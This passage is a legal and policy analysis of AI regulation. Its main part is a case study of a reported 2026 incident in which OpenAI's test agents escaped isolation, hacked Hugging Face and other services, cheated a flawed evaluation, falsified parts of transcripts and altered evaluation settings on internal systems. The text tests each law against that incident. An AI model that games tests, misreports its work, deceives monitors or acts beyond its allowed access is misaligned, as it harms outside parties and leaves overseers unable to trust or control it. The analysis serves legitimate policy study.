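The reserved list in President Trump's December 2025 order may have affected these counts. Brennen suggests that the list encouraged states to concentrate on child safety and data centres, though Brennen thinks both subjects would have drawn a lot of interest anyway. States passed 28 laws on data centres in the first half of 2026. If some of the 2026 chatbot laws passed because child safety was already on a list, they are weaker evidence about why child safety gets onto lists.

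### Laws on a catastrophe that had not happened

The clearest counterexamples are the laws on catastrophic risk. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, before any AI model had caused harm on the scale the laws describe and before Anthropic announced Mythos. Illinois's law is a weaker counterexample because the governor signed it three months after that announcement, although legislators there had introduced a similar bill in 2025. President Biden's 2023 order had already named AI evading human control as a danger. Committees in California and Illinois were among the 18 that Migineishvili and colleagues studied. Neither committee's report mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, but both states' legislatures still regulated loss of control.

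A defender of the theory could answer that a cascade can happen without a disaster. Kuran and Sunstein describe local cascades, which stay within one region or a core of activists, and many of the people who worry about advanced AI live in California. Loss of control is also easy to imagine, because films have shown it for decades. Representative Greene used just the word "skynet" to explain her objection to the 2025 moratorium.

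This answer has some force, but it makes the theory harder to test. Kuran and Sunstein say that a salient event generally triggers a cascade, and there was no obvious event here. If films and expert warnings drew enough attention to explain why states listed loss of control, the federal lists of powers reserved to the states should include it too. They don't, even though the same public heard the same warnings, so something besides public attention must explain the difference.

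### Other explanations

Industry lobbying probably explains much of what the lists cover, since companies had asked for preemption of state rules on frontier models in particular. Companies also have good access to state governments. Of the 35 outside participants who advised New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

But lobbying did not stop states from passing chatbot laws or frontier laws. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). That might mean companies had lost the argument, or that legislators had weakened the bills enough for companies to accept them. Kuran and Sunstein thought interest groups alone could not explain which risks governments regulate. In their account, a group often succeeds by feeding stories to journalists and testifying at hearings, so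 lobbying and public attention can work together.

The states' traditional powers explain some items that public attention cannot. The December order carved out the states' own purchasing of AI, which has no memorable victims, because a state normally decides what it buys. States have also long handled consumer protection, the second most common subject of state AI bills in 2025, with 113 introduced, according to AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*. But traditional powers do not justify leaving out catastrophic risk, because protecting residents from mass casualties is also a traditional job of the states.

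Some dangers, such as sexual images of children, are easier to define in law than others, such as a gradual loss of human influence. Migineishvili and colleagues found that committees recommended rules for "high-risk" systems or "misuse" without explaining either term, and that some reports never defined AI. Hung and colleagues observe that federal gaps tend to occur where harm is complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. These difficulties explain fairly well why the frontier laws leave out small harms that add up and accidents involving several companies' agents, but not why the laws include a model "evading" control, which none of them defines.

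Governments may also prefer to regulate risks that their agencies already understand. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests this as one reason for its results, since privacy and computer security already have established rules. This preference would explain why security flaws lead the federal count. It would also explain why the June 2026 order on federal testing covers only cyber capabilities, since the National Security Agency specializes in them and no agency has comparable experience with loss of control.

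Existing expertise can also make a well-regulated risk look neglected. The experts in MIT's survey rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but only 20 percent of the federal documents on fraud and scams mention the financial sector. AGORA mostly leaves out laws that do not specifically address AI, many of which banks already have to follow.

Public attention seems to explain the timing and number of the chatbot laws better than any of these alternatives. Lobbying and the usual division of work between Washington and the states explain the reserved lists better than public attention does.

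### Mentions, duties and enforcement

A document can mention a risk without requiring anyone to do anything about it. For each of the 24 risks, fewer than half of the federal documents that mentioned it described specific measures. Many of the documents are bills that never passed. All documents count equally, so a flood-monitoring bill's section on research fellowships at the National Weather Service counts as much as a major executive order.

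Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, tried to measure the strength of the rules as well. Franklin scored 21 laws, policies and company frameworks on 29 risks, giving one point for a mention, two for some provisions and three for provisions with a means of enforcement. The average score was 0.64, below the one point for a mention. The companies' voluntary policies had the best coverage of frontier risks. One person did the scoring, and a law written for a single purpose would naturally score zero on most of the 29 risks.

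Even a law with penalties may never have much effect. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination was suspended and later replaced, but it would still appear in any count of the laws that states enacted that year.

The federal count is also out of date for frontier models because it stops on 20 January 2026, before the announcement of Mythos, the June order and all the federal bills that would let officials halt a dangerous model. A new count would almost certainly include more documents on loss of control, but it would still leave out classified ones, which may matter for weapons and cyberattacks.

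Counting laws can also understate protection, because a frontier law in one large state can protect people in other states. OpenAI called the Illinois bill a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. Three frontier laws may therefore cover most of the country's leading developers.

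## The July 2026 agent incident tested against each text

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a useful test of the laws and proposals because it combines three features that many of them handle badly: it happened during a developer's own testing, it harmed an outside company, and no person planned or directed it.

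### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was generally released on 9 July, and a more capable internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from another research group spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

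Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and they looked for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

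These numbers are approximate. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they call those agents "often-unreliable".

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. It then disclosed that the agents had also entered accounts at four other public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

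In a separate incident on 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). METR did not investigate this incident.

In its technical report, OpenAI promised stronger isolation for its research systems, regular security tests, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning and a central incident team. It also paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had better controls, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

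### The texts side by side

For the proposals, the table assumes that Congress had enacted each one and that all its duties applied by July 2026.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What it required, or would have required, of OpenAI | Could California add its own rules on testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Probably no incident report | Yes |
| New York and Illinois frontier laws | Take effect in 2027 | Probably no incident report | Yes |
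| June 2026 executive order | In force | Nothing compulsory | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | A report, on the Commission's reading | Not applicable |
| 2025 moratorium | Rejected | Nothing | No, unless it refused the money under the later drafts |
| March 2026 recommendations | Proposal | Nothing | No |
| June 2026 draft | Proposal | A report within 15 days | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Introduced | Probably a report within 72 hours | Yes, except on disclosure, audits and reporting |
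| Senate draft | Under negotiation | Depends on its definition of catastrophic risk | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposal | Outside assessments, but no binding safety standard | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Approval for models it planned to release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests before internal use, and liability to Hugging Face | Yes |

### SB 53

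SB 53 was the only American frontier law in force in July. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests losses near $1 billion, so only the fourth kind, which covers models that deceive their developers, could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the conditions for that kind and find each one uncertain.

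One condition is that the agents used deception against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's later finding about falsified transcripts makes this condition much easier to meet. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program rather than the people monitoring them, but if a company reviews transcripts to supervise its agents, those transcripts are part of its monitoring.

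The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking against a set target, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the exception's wording better. On KQED's reading, a developer could avoid reporting any deception that occurred during a test of something else.

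The hardest condition to satisfy is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases risk somewhat, and that this incident was far from causing mass injury. California could answer that hundreds of agents had cooperated in a real cyberattack without human direction, and that the law lists such attacks as a danger. That is a reasonable argument, but OpenAI would have made the first judgement itself and could have decided in good faith that it had nothing to report. The reporting duty is so weak here more because the law excludes most harmless escapes than because it makes an exception for evaluations.

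It is also unclear whether the law covered the internal model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, which the legal research institute LawAI published with its advice on SB 53, notes that public data does not confirm whether OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train the model.

The state would have learned little from a report. According to LawAI, the law requires only a brief account of what happened and when, why the event counts as reportable and whether the company was using the model internally. Under the act, California's emergency office cannot order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. A developer also cannot report an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI says it learned of this one from Hugging Face. LawAI therefore recommends requiring developers to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

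State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that his earlier bill SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This seems plausible because SB 1047 would have required reasonable safeguards as well as reports. New York's original RAISE Act might also have fitted the incident better, because it listed a model acting without a user's prompt.

#### Attempts to amend the law

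California executive order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers events like this one. LawAI proposes making observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, reportable whether or not they cause harm. Its proposal would also let the emergency office add new kinds of incident by regulation, so the state wouldn't have to wait for a new statute each time AI agents do something unexpected.

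OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the incident on OpenAI's own computers, which may be the better warning about loss of control. However, OpenAI separately asked for stronger security requirements to stop models from circumventing internal controls.

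Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the rules might still be necessary. This concern would be more serious if California applied the new duties to start-ups, but SB 53's heaviest duties currently apply only to large developers.

### The June order and the EU AI Act

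The executive order on cyber testing covers the ability OpenAI was measuring, but its tests are voluntary, so it could not have required the company to do anything. The tests also take place before a planned release, and OpenAI had no plan to release the internal model. The revoked 2023 order would probably have required OpenAI to report the results of its hacking tests, because that order's duties did not depend on a release.

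In Europe, OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but LawAI argues that the AI Act may not have required it to. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property might apply, and "property" seems to mean physical objects.

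The Commission's guidelines and the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fill this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither document binds a court. LawAI thinks their wording covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. The breach of OpenAI's own research computers may fit even more easily, because the guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure".

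The Act's market condition was a further problem because the internal model was never meant for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol helps bring the incident within the Act because OpenAI released it while the incident was under way. An incident counts even if a model contributed only indirectly, and LawAI argues that a report triggered by Sol would also have to include the internal model. If only unreleased models had taken part, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

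OpenAI's conduct suggests that much depends on interpretation. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office. The office's enforcement powers also began only on 2 August, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the proposals would have changed

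The 2025 moratorium would have made little immediate difference to reporting, because SB 53 probably required no report. It would have done more damage later, because California could not have enforced a better definition of an incident until the ban ended. Under one of the later drafts, the state could have avoided this by turning down the federal money. Congress would have kept states from applying what they learned from the incident, without creating any federal duty in return.

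The March 2026 recommendations would have produced much the same result. Testing an unreleased model is part of AI development, which the White House wants to bar states from regulating. National security agencies would have had to understand what frontier models can do, but OpenAI would not have had to tell them about the attack.

The June 2026 draft makes every loss of control over a frontier model reportable, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would have had to report both incidents to CAISI, the federal testing centre, assuming the internal model met the computing threshold. But section 121 would have stopped California from setting rules for isolating a model during tests. The section explicitly covers evaluation before deployment, so the dispute over whether internal use counts as deployment would hardly have mattered. The draft would have required OpenAI to write a safety framework and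 hire auditors, but it did not specify how securely the company had to contain its agents.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act leaves states more room. California could have required secure testing environments but could not have improved its incident reports, so the reforms under N-9-26 would largely have been pointless. The Commerce Secretary could have tried to suspend the internal model under the bill's emergency power, but would have needed evidence that the model might soon cause a catastrophe the bill lists. A much smaller attack would have been relevant but perhaps not enough.

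Among the bills that keep stronger state laws, the MONITOR Act covers this incident poorly. As reported, it requires approval only for a release, so OpenAI could have tested the internal model without approval. The SAFE AI Act covers the incident best, because government evaluators would have examined the model before internal use and OpenAI would have been liable for its agents' unintended actions against Hugging Face. The liability rule would not have covered the commands on OpenAI's own computers, because those commands harmed no third party.

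### Computer crime and negligence

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to break into test targets, but there is no evidence that the staff meant them to attack Hugging Face. An agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it. A company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit for its benefit, but courts have not treated software as an employee.

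LawAI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case and should test it. It also thinks Congress should extend the act to developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents. A recklessness standard would suit these facts much better than an intent standard. The question would be whether OpenAI knew that its agents might escape and ran the test without reasonable precautions.

Hugging Face could also sue for negligence, and it is in a better position than most victims of an escaped agent. It caught the intrusion and OpenAI admitted responsibility, so Hugging Face would not have to prove whose agents they were. OpenAI had also publicly described its precautions, so a court could compare its conduct with that description. Damages would be the difficulty, because Hugging Face's losses seem to be mainly response costs and exposed data, and many courts restrict negligence claims for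 purely financial loss.

### California's suit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisance. Both are general laws that don't mention AI.

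The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were secure while ignoring or missing several weeks of signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

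Public nuisance is an old doctrine covering conditions that endanger a community, such as a polluted stream. It lets a court order a company to remove a danger before more people are harmed, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone intended harm. Courts disagree about how broadly it applies. A California appeals court made paint companies pay towards removing lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company does not endanger the general public. Bonta answers that the same testing could put any computer connected to the internet at risk, and the 80 other losses of control may be his best evidence.

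The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from those practices. If a judge counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 losses of control would cost each defendant only $200,000. The total could be far larger if the judge counted every misled customer. Either way, the order would probably matter more than the penalties, because it could set rules for testing that no American statute contains.

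OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company points to its technical report, METR's investigation and its new safeguards. Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. That supports the claim that the problem is common, but competitors' carelessness does not excuse a company from taking care.

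OpenAI's formal answer to the complaint is due in mid-December at the earliest, because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. Other states have taken a softer approach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that asked the company to account for the breach.

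The suit would probably have survived most of the federal proposals, because they preserve general law in some form. But OpenAI would have had new arguments. For example, under the March recommendations it could have argued that a court order about how to test models regulates AI development, whatever law the judge relied on.

### If a customer had directed the attack

Suppose instead that a customer pays for GPT-5.6 Sol after its release, gets past its safeguards and directs a group of agents, step by step, to break into Hugging Face and copy the same data. The damage would be the same, but several of the legal answers would change.

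| Text | Attack during OpenAI's own test | Attack directed by a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Hard to prove that anyone intended it | The customer is guilty |
| EU AI Act | Unclear whether the internal model is covered | Covers the model, if OpenAI sells it in the EU |
| March 2026 recommendations | States can use general law against OpenAI | States may not penalise OpenAI for the customer's crime |
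| June 2026 draft | States may not regulate the testing | States may regulate the sale and use of the model |
| MONITOR Act | No approval needed for the internal model | OpenAI needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | OpenAI is liable for unintended actions | Liability depends on whose intention counts |

The result under criminal law changes most. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same intrusion, it would likely have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and could have faced an indictment or sanctions. An ordinary customer would face the same charge, although a conviction would not help Hugging Face much if the customer was abroad or had no money.

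OpenAI would often be in an easier legal position. In a negligence suit, it could blame the customer, and a court would hold OpenAI responsible only if the company should have foreseen the crime and taken better precautions. Bonta could still argue that OpenAI had misled people about its safeguards. The June 2026 draft would be stricter about reporting, because it covers failures of a model's safeguards as well as losses of control.

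The result under SB 53 would be the same as before, with less room for argument. The model would not have deceived OpenAI, and nobody would have lost control of it. The customer's directions would arguably count as human oversight, and a cyberattack carried out under human oversight falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI would not have to report the attack to California, even though it would know that a paying customer had used its product to break into another company.
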